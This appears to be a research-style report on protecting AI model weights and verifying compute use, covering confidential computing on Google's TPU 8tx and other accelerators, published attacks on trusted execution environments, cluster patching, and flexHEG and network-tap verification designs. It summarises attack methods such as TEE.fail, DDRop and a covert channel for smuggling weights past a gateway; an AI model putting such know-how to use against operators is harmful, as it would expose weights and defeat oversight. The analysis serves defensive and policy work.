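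Google has not directly explained why it chose AMD over Axion for the 8tx. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google had a tested and audited confidential-computing system only for x86 processors. Good evidence supports this inference. Google's list of supported confidential machines includes AMD and Intel processors but no Axion, and AMD says that Google's security experts have closely reviewed the firmware of its security processor. Axion may also lack the circuits for this kind of protection, which auditing could not fix.

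TechRadar cites ServeTheHome's explanation for why Google used an AMD processor from 2024. The 8t connects to its host through an older version of PCIe, so AMD's newest processor would not have made the connection faster. ServeTheHome also ties the choice to Google's schedule for qualifying the system in 2027, which suggests that many customers will have to wait until then. Neither reason explains why Google turned to AMD in the first place.

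Google had recent experience with this type of host. Google Cloud's *Release notes* (2026) show that in August it made generally available a confidential machine with the same generation of AMD processor and one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. Around the same time, Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines. Google's customers could therefore use confidential computing on an Nvidia accelerator before they could use it on Google's own.

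### Why did Google build it in 2026?

When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs in its own buildings, it doesn't need to protect the weights from an outside operator. It still has reason to worry about hackers and disloyal employees, but it can use guards, access rules and hardened servers against them. A customer that rents TPUs from Google can't inspect those measures, so it has more reason to want proof from the hardware.

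Google now has many such customers. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, says there are nearly 100 and that some can now install TPUs in their own data centres. According to TechRadar, Lohmeyer told reporters that selected customers could do this with the 8tx, and Oracle plans to offer TPUs on its cloud. Google can't rely on its own guards in someone else's building, and a developer may have to place its weights on machines that a third company runs. This probably created much of the demand that was missing in 2025.

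Google also lacks full control over its in-house chips. Broadcom reportedly helped design the 8t, and MediaTek led the design of the 8i, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. TSMC manufactures at least the main dies. With AMD hosts, the 8tx also depends on AMD's security firmware and on how quickly AMD fixes it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

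Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers used Apple's own chips, with the same kinds of secure boot and key storage as its phones, and an operating system cut down for this one job. Apple also publishes the server software so outside researchers can inspect it. A user's phone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running a published version.

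Apple had several advantages over Google. It had spent years building secure chips for phones and could reuse much of that work in a server. It ran one service with its own software, while TPU customers bring many different programs, and it needed the protection only for inference. It also had a strong commercial reason to do the work, because it had promised users that not even Apple could read their requests.

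In June 2026, Apple extended the service to hardware that it does not control. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe a version on Google's cloud that combines four main protections:

- Intel's TDX isolates the virtual machine on the CPU.
- Nvidia's confidential computing protects the data on Blackwell GPUs.
- Google's Titan chip provides the root of trust for the server and checks how it starts.
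- Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host, so that outsiders can check the layer beneath the virtual machine.

This version had to meet Apple's existing rules, including a ban on special access for administrators while the service is running. Apple therefore kept control of the security requirements even though other companies supplied the hardware. But the extension needed finished products from Intel and Nvidia and joint engineering with Google. Nvidia's software for encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs had come into use only a few months earlier, so Apple could hardly have built a multi-GPU version with that protection much sooner.

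Google supplied the cloud for this service, but the accelerators came from Nvidia. Google did not announce the 8tx until five months later. A confidential TPU might have competed for this work if it had been ready, though Apple may have had other reasons to prefer GPUs.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is good evidence that a company with full control can move quickly on inference. We can infer little from it about training, because its servers answer separate requests and do not have to exchange gradients at every step.

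### Where do Amazon, AMD and Microsoft stand?

Other companies also control several of the necessary parts. Amazon designs its Trainium accelerators and runs them in its own cloud. Its Nitro system isolates customers' machines from Amazon's staff and from each other, and can verify a server's software before releasing the key to a model's weights. But in early 2026, elsiejang1 found no public sign that Trainium itself had protection like that of Nvidia's GPUs.

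AMD makes both server CPUs and Instinct accelerators. Its CPUs provide the trusted host for Google's 8tx, but in early 2026 Instinct accelerators had no TEE of their own. An Instinct GPU could join a CPU's TEE instead, but elsiejang1 considers this fallback weaker because security then depends on the CPU and the link between the two.

The 8tx also relies on an AMD processor to admit the accelerator, but Google and AMD promise hardware isolation inside the TPU as well. They have not published the details that determine how much stronger this makes the 8tx.

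| Accelerator | Confidential computing | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | Not supported, though the chip has a root of trust and secure boot | October 2025 |
| Google TPU 8tx | Announced for inference and small-scale training, "coming soon" | November 2026 |
| Apple's server chips | In production for Apple's own inference service | Since 2024 |
| Amazon Trainium | No known equivalent of Nvidia's protection on the chip, but Nitro isolates the server | Early 2026 |
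| AMD Instinct | No TEE on the chip, but it can connect to a CPU's TEE | Early 2026 |
| Microsoft Maia | Unclear | November 2026 |

Amazon and AMD may have added features since early 2026, so their rows are less certain than Google's. Microsoft's Maia is harder to judge. TechRadar describes the Maia 300 as trading raw computing power for 2.5 times the memory bandwidth, but that description does not establish what security features the chip has.

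The order in which these companies acted matches the demand they faced more closely than how much of the system they controlled. Nvidia sells most of its accelerators for use in other companies' data centres, and it began work on the feature after a customer asked for it. Apple acted early because of a promise to its users. Amazon and Google controlled more of the system than Nvidia did but had weaker reasons to hurry. Control seems to help once a company decides to build the feature, as it did for Apple.

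### One unprotected kind of chip can expose the weights

Large AI developers increasingly use several kinds of accelerator. Google's TPUs train and run both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025). Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, about 400,000 bought and 600,000 rented, and SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic uses them mainly for training. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI has added AMD accelerators and its own chip to its Nvidia fleet.

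This makes a developer less dependent on any one supplier, but it weakens the case for protecting only some of the chips. Every group of accelerators that runs a model needs a full copy of the weights, so a thief, who needs only one copy, can choose which group to steal it from.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer runs the same model on two kinds of chip, and that in a given year thieves have a 1% chance of stealing the weights from the protected kind and a 10% chance of stealing them from the unprotected kind. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or 10.9%. Making the protected chips ten times safer would reduce the total only to 10.1%, while cutting the unprotected chips' risk to 1% would reduce it to about 2%. A thief who knows which chips are weaker would concentrate on those.

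The developer could keep its most valuable weights off the unprotected chips, but then it couldn't use those chips for its best model. If they provided 40% of its computing power and its total were growing 2.6-fold a year, losing them would set it back by a little over six months of growth. It could use them for smaller models, though elsiejang1 warns that keeping the two groups of chips apart becomes harder as a company uses more kinds of hardware.

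Training is especially hard to divide this way. If a developer trains a model on ordinary TPUs and then runs it only on protected GPUs, the weights have already spent weeks or months on the TPUs. The 8tx would not change this for a large training run.

Even if every supplier offered protection, the developer would still have to make the different versions work together. Each supplier has its own certificates, approved firmware and attestation reports, so the key service needs a separate way to check each kind of chip. An error in any of these checks could release the weights to the wrong machine.

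A developer can reduce the problem by putting accelerators without a TEE in data centres where it controls physical access and chooses the staff, and using those with a TEE where another company runs the site. This keeps the less secure chips away from the people the developer trusts least, but doesn't close the security gap between the two kinds of chip.

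## What happens when a flaw is found after the chips are installed?

A developer that rents machines because they have a TEE depends on that TEE for as long as it uses them. If researchers find a flaw in the second year, the operator may already have installed tens of thousands of the affected chips. Early buyers take more of this risk than later ones, because outsiders need time to get the hardware and work out how it behaves. Nvidia began selling Grace Hopper, a combined CPU and GPU, in 2023. About three years later, *PAGE404* (October 2026) examined how this product separates customers who share one GPU, and the paper's reviewers thought it was the first security analysis of the chip.

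### Which faults can a maker repair?

A chipmaker can replace most firmware after the sale, but not the first code a chip runs, which is part of the silicon, or the secret key that identifies the chip. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's identity key is stored in fuses that Nvidia sets during manufacture, and nobody can change it afterwards.

The H100 signs attestation reports with a key derived from a fused secret and measurements of certain firmware, not with the identity key itself. If the derived key leaks through a firmware flaw, corrected firmware gives the chip a new one, but if the fused secret leaks, the chip permanently loses any trustworthy way to identify itself.

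Some weaknesses are deliberate. Designers may leave out a check because it would slow the chip too much or use too much memory, and a firmware update usually can't add the check later.

### Attacks from SGX to 2026

Many of the early attacks on SGX let other software on the same machine read an enclave's secrets. Intel responded with updates to microcode (low-level code inside the processor) and, for some faults, with new chips. It now plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

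The newer TEEs, which protect whole virtual machines, have had plenty of flaws too. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of weaknesses in AMD's SEV-SNP and four in Intel's TDX, published between 2022 and 2026. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde demonstrated one of the most serious recent attacks, Fabricked, which let someone who controlled a server's software read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports, without touching the hardware. AMD acknowledged the flaw and supplied corrected firmware through the server makers, according to its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. In September 2026, *Mior* described another software-only attack with much the same effects. It abused the same part of the processor, which the first repair had apparently not secured.

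Other attacks need physical access to the server's memory. Of these, TEE.fail, from October 2025, matters most for AI because it also affected GPUs. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors, including some in fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Nvidia's GPU protection depends on the CPU's confidential virtual machine, so the stolen keys let them pass attestation and run AI work without a TEE. The owner of a model's weights could have unknowingly sent the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no sign at the time that anyone had used the attack outside research, and that software countermeasures were likely to be expensive.

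In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited the lack of freshness, a guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it. Intel and AMD omit this guarantee so that their memory encryption can cover the large memories of cloud servers. On Intel's TDX, the researchers could forge the evidence that a virtual machine had started in a trusted state. Intel's stronger optional mode would protect other customers' virtual machines from some of the tampering but would not prevent this forgery.

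The flaw can also be in the protocol machines use to communicate. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a client could check a genuine server through remote attestation and then send its encrypted data to a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A software update can fix such a flaw without new chips, but engineers first have to agree on a better protocol.

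There is less evidence about accelerators themselves. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that GPUThor, an attack that corrupts GPU memory, gave researchers full control of a computer with an RTX A6000 workstation card. The attack worked even with error correction on, which Nvidia had recommended for a year as the remedy for this type of attack (Amir, 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*). Data-centre accelerators such as the H100 use a different type of memory, so the result may not apply to them. The reviewers of *PAGE404* would have liked a stronger attack, such as one that recovered a language model's inputs or outputs. Neither result demonstrates the theft of weights from a GPU in confidential mode.

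| Attack | What failed | Access needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Attestation on SGX servers with older memory | Physical, with equipment costing under $1,000 | None promised, as Intel considers it out of scope |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Memory protection on Intel and AMD servers with older memory | Physical | None promised, as both makers consider it out of scope |
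| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Secrecy of attestation keys on current servers, and with it GPU attestation | Physical, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel considers it out of scope and AMD plans no fix |
| Fabricked, 2026 | Memory protection and attestation on AMD servers | Control of the server's software | Firmware update |
| Attestation protocol flaw, July 2026 | Assurance that data goes to the machine the client checked | A compromised machine and a way to divert the connection | New protocol, with standards work under way |
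| GPUThor, August 2026 | Integrity of memory on workstation GPUs | Software running on the GPU | The recommended remedy did not stop it |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Freshness of memory, and attestation on TDX | Control of the server's software and one brief visit, with $159 of parts | Optional Intel mode helps in part |

### Outside the threat model

The makers' replies to the physical attacks were short. Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated an earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's reply, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), said AMD planned no mitigations for the same reason. AMD has also excluded attacks that aren't physical. When researchers showed how a server's operator could trace a protected program's memory use, AMD's *TDXRay* classed the techniques as known and out of scope, and advised software developers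 to write code that reveals less.

A chipmaker may fix a flaw even when its threat model excludes the attack. In December 2025, AMD released firmware to counter an attack that required physical access, though it noted in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack was outside its threat model. AMD could fix that flaw fairly easily because it was in firmware. Adding freshness, which prevents an attacker from replaying old data, to the memory of every server would probably require new circuits and reduce performance somewhat.

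Customers can easily expect more protection than the specification promises. Cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud company, whose staff can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might get the brief physical access their attack required, including contractors, people who handle parts in transit, and governments that can compel a data centre to let them in.

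RAND's conditions for SL4 include a TEE that resists physical attacks, so a processor can do everything its maker promises and still not meet SL4. Processors fall further short of SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, who could easily afford $159 of parts. Their draft requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including in the accelerator's memory and the cores that do the arithmetic. They also object that Nvidia's Blackwell relies on a CPU's TEE to isolate its memory and verify code. TEE.fail affected GPUs because of this kind of dependence.

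Small signs suggest that makers will go further for some customers. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that in November 2026 AMD was building protection against physical attacks into its Versal Gen 2 chips. Versal chips are reprogrammable processors, a separate line from the server CPUs that host AI accelerators.

### Repairing a cluster of 100,000 accelerators

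Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, and researchers find a firmware flaw like Fabricked. The chipmaker sends corrected firmware to the server makers, which can take a while to build it into their own updates. In its May bulletin, AMD (2026) listed some fixes it had released to server makers on 25 November 2025, more than five months earlier. Operators with quick suppliers could have installed these fixes before the bulletin came out, but others might still have been waiting for them when attackers could read about the flaws.

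Until the servers are updated, the operator must decide whether its key service should keep issuing keys to those with the old firmware, which leaves the weights exposed, or refuse them, which stops the cluster. Updating in small batches takes about four days. Keeping the whole cluster idle for that long would waste about $10 million if each accelerator rents for $1 an hour, and proportionally more at higher rents. The operator could update all the servers at once, but a faulty update would then disable all of them. Many operators would probably keep the cluster running and accept a few days of exposure.

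Once every server has the new firmware, the operator raises the minimum version that the key service accepts. AMD's bulletins list new attestation values for this purpose. The operator also replaces any keys that an attacker could have read, including those for the weights and for connections between servers. The new keys protect only data encrypted with them, so a thief who copied the old encrypted weights and the old key can still decrypt those weights.

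If one chip's identity key leaks, the maker revokes that chip's certificate, and key services that check for revocation stop trusting the chip. But the maker must first learn which chip's key leaked. TEE.fail worked on machines that still counted as trusted, so a careful thief could keep using a stolen key for a long time.

A leak at the factory is much worse, because the maker uses one signing key to certify many chips. If the maker revoked the certificate for that key, all 100,000 accelerators could fail attestation at once. The maker could recertify the chips with a new key if it had a reliable list of the genuine ones. New certificates would not help if the leak had also exposed the chips' own secret keys.

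The only full fix for a fault in the silicon is to replace the chip. Replacing 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, and it makes sense only if a corrected version exists. Newer chips sometimes have the same flaw. TEE.fail, for example, affected Intel's Xeon 6 as well as the earlier 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons. If researchers found a deep flaw one year after a chip's release, a corrected design could take another three years, and by then the original chip would be going out of frontier use anyway. The operator's more realistic options are to move its most valuable weights elsewhere, or to guard the building more closely and keep using the chips.

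### Should an operator wait for a more mature version?

An operator that waits lets others discover the early flaws and avoids filling a data centre with chips it can't repair. Waiting also avoids false confidence in the hardware. For example, a developer might move its weights to a foreign data centre because the machines there have TEEs. If those TEEs turn out to be weak, the weights are less safe than they were at home without a TEE.

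Imperfect protection still makes theft harder. An administrator who has taken over a server without a TEE can read the weights from memory, perhaps from another country, but if the server has a TEE, they need an unpatched flaw or physical access to the machine. The makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover, but this matters less in a developer's own building, where guards and cameras are fairly good at preventing such access.

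Whether this is worth the money depends mostly on how much speed is lost. Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen model would cost its developer $1 billion, and that the risk of theft over the life of a cluster of 10,000 accelerators is 10%. For well-adapted inference, a 3% loss of speed costs about $9 million in extra accelerators. The protection pays for itself if it cuts the risk from 10% to 9.1%, which even a TEE with known weaknesses could plausibly do. For training, a 21% loss costs about $80 million, so the protection would have to cut the risk to 2%, which such a TEE is much less likely to do.

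Supporters of early adoption also argue that mechanisms mature only through use and outside testing, and there is evidence for this. In February 2026, AMD (2026) published fixes for flaws that its own and outside auditors had found in its server processors, including one in a debugging interface that was rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Testing would work better if chipmakers published more. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's confidential mode hides nearly all of the GPU's control registers from the server, but 1,042 fields still return values, and Nvidia doesn't document what they do.

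Testing leads to repairs only when the chipmaker accepts responsibility for the flaw. The Battering RAM researchers told Intel and AMD about their attack in February 2025. SecurityWeek reported that they expected more advanced attacks to work on newer memory because the underlying issue remained, and within a year TEE.fail and DDRop had shown that newer memory was vulnerable. An operator that waits will get firmware with fewer bugs, but it could wait indefinitely for resistance to physical attacks unless customers demand it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers can gain this influence only by approaching chipmakers while a chip's architecture is still open.

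The case for adopting hardware security features early to protect model weights is strong for inference, as long as the developer keeps its other defences. It is weaker for large training runs, mainly because the features slow them down. Today's features alone aren't enough to reach SL5, but a developer that needs SL5 still has good reason to use them and report what goes wrong.

### When the owner of the chips is the adversary

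Checks between rival states are harder, because guards don't protect against physical attacks when they work for the state that is cheating. If that state needed one DDRop device in each of 12,500 servers, the parts would cost about $2 million, less than 0.1% of the price of the accelerators.

Some blockchain networks already face this problem because they rely on TEEs in computers that strangers own. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how the WireTap researchers joined one network's test version with a forged attestation and received a secret meant only for trusted members. They recommended that such networks stop letting anyone join as a trusted member. This remedy wouldn't work for an agreement between rivals, because it would exclude the party that most needs checking. Untrusted owners can also try to remove limits built into a chip. Krohn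 (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, reported removing the limits on computing power and memory that Nvidia had set on a cryptocurrency-mining version of its A100.

The argument that imperfect protection still helps by making attacks harder is also weaker here. A thief may give up if protected weights are somewhat harder to steal, but an inspector who accepts a forged report is worse off than one who never had a report and kept looking. Unique chip identities help a little, because if the inspector expects reports from 100,000 different chips, a cheat with one stolen key can't forge them all.

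Baker and colleagues expect that parties could get around on-chip checks until research has made substantial progress, and they say insecure chips may have to be replaced. They propose combining six largely independent kinds of evidence, including separate monitoring devices, interviews and whistleblowers. On-chip checks could then contribute before they are fully reliable, as long as the agreement doesn't depend on them alone. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what happens when someone announces a flaw. Otherwise, one side could use the news as an excuse to stop reporting, or as grounds for an accusation that nobody could disprove.

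States therefore have good reason to wait before relying on these mechanisms, but postponing tests would prolong the delay. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the proposed designs. A pilot on a small cluster would let both sides attack the hardware while a successful attack would still do them little harm.

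## Can protection be added without waiting for a new accelerator?

A pilot can start on existing machines. Engineers can change the machines' software or firmware, attach new parts to them, or record the data that enter and leave the building. These methods avoid most of the years it takes to design a chip, but operators still have to install the protection on thousands of machines and keep it working.

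### Software, firmware, added parts or a new chip

Petrie and Aarne compared four ways to add flexHEG checks to accelerators. The easiest is software that runs in a TEE on the server's CPU. The CPU and GPU use secret keys to sign a record of the programs and data that a developer loads, and an auditor later compares this record with the developer's detailed logs. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were already working on such records in early 2025. This approach requires no changes to the chips. The records can show that a declared training run happened as claimed, but they can't stop the owner from running the machine without the software and using the accelerators for something else.

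Firmware gives more control, because secure boot rejects code that the manufacturer hasn't signed. For example, new firmware could make an accelerator stop working unless it regularly received a signed licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The regulator could withhold the next licence until auditors had evidence that the owner was following the rules. The licence can arrive by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection. But if each licence lasts three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to that long. Firmware could also add location verification to some existing chips.

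*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) calls a firmware version the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed off-switch. It also proposes a much more secure version for future chips, which would spread thousands of independent security blocks across each accelerator but would not be available until after the next design cycle.

The third option is a retrofit, in which a technician plugs a checking device into a spare slot in the server or replaces an existing part with one that does the checks. The fourth option, integrated hardware, puts the checks in the accelerator or on its board.

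| Route | Time to readiness | Whose cooperation it needs | What it can guarantee | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Near term | The developer and the operator | How the machine was used while the software ran | The owner runs other software or breaks the CPU's TEE |
| Firmware | 2–4 years for full checks, probably less for a simple licence | The maker of the chip that runs the firmware | Past use and limits on future use | An attacker gets past secure boot, or auditors can't verify code on a proprietary chip |
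| Retrofitted hardware | 2–4 years if the parts fit easily | The operator, and often the maker of the server or network card | Past use, and future use if the part can stop the accelerator | An attacker disconnects the part or feeds it false data |
| Integrated hardware | 3.7–7.9 years | The accelerator's maker | Past and future use, with the best access to data | Outsiders find it hard to audit, and it can't protect older chips |

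The table's estimate for integrated hardware includes the years in which new chips replace old ones, while its 2–4 years for a retrofit cover only the time until deployment could happen. A retrofit begun in April 2025 could be ready between 2027 and 2029, so a slow retrofit could still be ready later than a fast chip project.

### A small processor in a sealed box

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the flexHEG idea, required that even a very sophisticated attacker be unable to bypass the mechanism without permanently disabling the device. It also required that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

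Petrie and Aarne divide the job between a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its work against a rule, such as a limit on the arithmetic used to train a model. It then signs a certificate that the work complied, without revealing the model. To catch false claims, it could repeat a small sample of the accelerator's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it fast enough to check one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

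A separate processor can be much simpler than an accelerator, and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator maker's secrets. Rival states could then compare scans of randomly chosen chips with the published design. A set number of the parties would have to sign any update to the rules, so no single government could impose new limits.

The enclosure protects the processor and its measurements. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors can visit and the agreement allows some delay in discovering violations. A tamper-responsive enclosure immediately erases the keys or disables the accelerator. For example, its walls might contain a fine conductive mesh, with a circuit that responds when cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties.

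Such enclosures already protect cryptographic equipment. In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But it isn't clear how well they would resist a state. An accelerator is also harder to enclose because of its heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which air or liquid has to carry out through the enclosure without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest using metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path inside, or a closed liquid loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

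A larger enclosure is easier to design because it can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack instead of fitting around each chip, but more parts can fail inside it. If 2% of accelerators fail each year and nobody may open the enclosure for four years, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about six on average, or 8% of its computing power. The operator could build in spares, but 8% more accelerators would cost far more than the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne think buyers would typically accept. Spares also work less well in Google's TPU clusters, where each chip passes data to its neighbours and a failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

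### Replacing the network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the most promising version for outside developers to be one that puts the guarantee processor in the network card, which connects accelerators to the network between servers. The card already handles the data, so it can inspect and encrypt it, and it can block exchanges with machines outside an approved group. Network cards can also be replaced. Amazon, for example, was planning to fit its own in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

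A card like this could help count the operations behind a model, even when thousands of accelerators share the work:

1. Each card starts a log with its own accelerator's count at zero, and raises the count as the accelerator works.
2. When the accelerator sends data, the card attaches its whole log.
3. The receiving card adds any accelerators it doesn't have in its own log. For those it already has, it keeps the higher count.
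4. When a result leaves the cluster, the log gives the work of every accelerator that could have contributed to it.

Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator in the log prevents double counting. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations, a second does 1,000 more, and the result returns to the first. A single running total would count the first 2,000 operations twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. The log for a million accelerators would take up only about 30 megabytes.

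However, the card can't monitor data that accelerators in the same server or rack exchange over NVLink, because that data doesn't pass through it. An H100's NVLink connections carry 900 GB per second, compared with 128 GB per second over PCIe, the route to the wider network. The card could check the accelerator's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential computing blocks such access, so an operator might have to choose between memory checks and confidential computing. Large cloud companies also have their own network cards and security software, which would be costly to replace.

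Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale readiness by 2027 and estimated that an outside group could develop a working version for $10–100 million. Their estimates for the four main projects (the enclosure, the processor, a reliable record of the work and the automated checks) add up to roughly 40–90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. Their most optimistic schedule was two years, so a late start would have missed the 2027 target.

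Funding began on a much smaller scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* invited proposals to speed up the prototyping of flexHEG chips. The fund's list of grants, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, includes a $233,000 grant shared by Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, about 2% of the low end of Petrie and Aarne's budget.

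By late 2026, engineers had built or demonstrated some of the pieces:

- An early flexHEG prototype took detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use from outside the chip.
- A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, demonstrated a tamper response that physically destroys a GPU.
- The start-up TamperSec was developing enclosures for AI hardware, and an undated job notice from jonathan h shows it hiring engineers for prototypes.
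- AMD's tamper-resistant, reprogrammable Versal chips have a second piece of silicon that covers the back of the chip and stops it from starting if someone damages or removes the cover, according to Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*.

AMD's reprogrammable Versal chip could save a flexHEG team some work, because Petrie and Aarne had already suggested using this kind of chip for the guarantee processor. AMD also lists data-centre networking among the chip's intended markets. But the cover protects only the Versal chip, so the accelerator beside it would still need an enclosure. Nobody appears to have announced a complete flexHEG system on a data-centre accelerator, and one now looks very unlikely to be ready for large-scale use in 2027.

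### Recording what enters and leaves the cluster

Inspectors could leave the accelerators alone and watch the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. A hidden training run is of little use if its owner can't get the model out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway for these cables that would work as follows:

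1. The gateway overwrites parts of each message's address information that could hide a secret signal, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
2. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
3. The operator stores the full contents for as long as the agreement requires.
4. The inspector chooses hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks that it produces the same result.

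If 0.1% of the operator's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

The operator and the inspector don't have to trust the same chip. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the light in the relevant fibres, so the operator can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the operator hasn't changed them. This matters because, as Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* explains, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed. An attacker can hide a malicious circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

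The amount of data is manageable. Cankaya and colleagues assume a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of data sent for each token:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB per second

This estimate is deliberately high, because most of the 200 bytes are standard text wrapped around each token. Even so, it is less than the 50 GB per second that a single GPU's 400-gigabit network card can carry. A reprogrammable chip that costs about $4,000 could compute the hashes using about 13% of its circuits. The hard drives to store a year of data would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at under 1% of the data centre's cost. Suitable network taps are already on sale, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar devices to record trades.

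If all 100,000 network cards inside the cluster ran at full speed, they would carry 5 million GB per second, or 125,000 times the outside traffic. This internal traffic would give inspectors much more direct evidence of training. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists the unsolved problems with recording it, including whether the light is still strong enough after a splitter and whether factories could make enough taps. Baker and colleagues think some taps could be added to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would have to wait for redesigned hardware next to the chip.

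The outside gateway can also leak. A model's answers can vary slightly when a facility reruns the same request, so the inspector has to allow small differences. A cheat could use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs running at full speed, that could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives identical answers every time could prevent most of this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's release of such software for a large production model. The gateway also can't stop data from leaving through a hidden radio or an undeclared cable, so inspectors would still have to search and monitor the building.

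No one had built the gateway when the paper came out in 2026. The team's simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the 100,000-GPU cluster, though it used ordinary Python code rather than specialised hardware. The team expects a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a wider system based on network taps. That design is also at an early stage and still needs criticism on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

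Progress on AI verification has been uneven, according to a tracker from the British verification company Amodo, cited in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Amodo found significant progress in the algorithms for checking a cluster's work, but rated physical security, audits and ways to ensure taps are installed correctly "not on track". It also found that attempts to defeat the rerunning of work had not begun. Both companies would benefit from more spending on verification, so they have an interest in pointing out gaps. Amodo's head, tomsmilton, says in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that AI companies and their employees are now asking for verification technology.

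### Using the CPU's TEE for an accelerator without one

A developer that mainly wants to protect its weights has a simpler option. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe using a TEE on the CPU instead of one on the accelerator. The CPU's TEE receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them and passes them to the accelerator, which becomes an extension of the TEE.

An operator can pair a trusted execution environment (TEE) with an existing accelerator in two ways. In the first, the hardware lets only the TEE communicate with the accelerator. The accelerator might also have memory that the CPU can write to but not read, so that weights loaded there can't be read back by the same route. In the second, the TEE is a whole virtual machine, and the accelerator is assigned to it. This is simpler, but it gives an attacker a complete operating system in which to look for flaws.

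Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this fallback is "not airtight". The weights travel unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator, so an attacker may be able to observe that link or use a side-channel attack. For the whole system to be secure, the accelerator must also isolate its data, encrypt its memory and turn off debugging tools. The fallback therefore works best for an accelerator that already has many of the necessary features. It also depends completely on the CPU's TEE, which attacks such as TEE.fail have broken.

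Even so, it is better than leaving the weights open to every administrator. It could help companies that use accelerators such as Amazon's Trainium or AMD's Instinct, neither of which was known to have its own TEE in early 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that developers can protect weights on current hardware without special governance chips. That claim is reasonable for theft through software, but current TEEs don't resist someone who can open the server.

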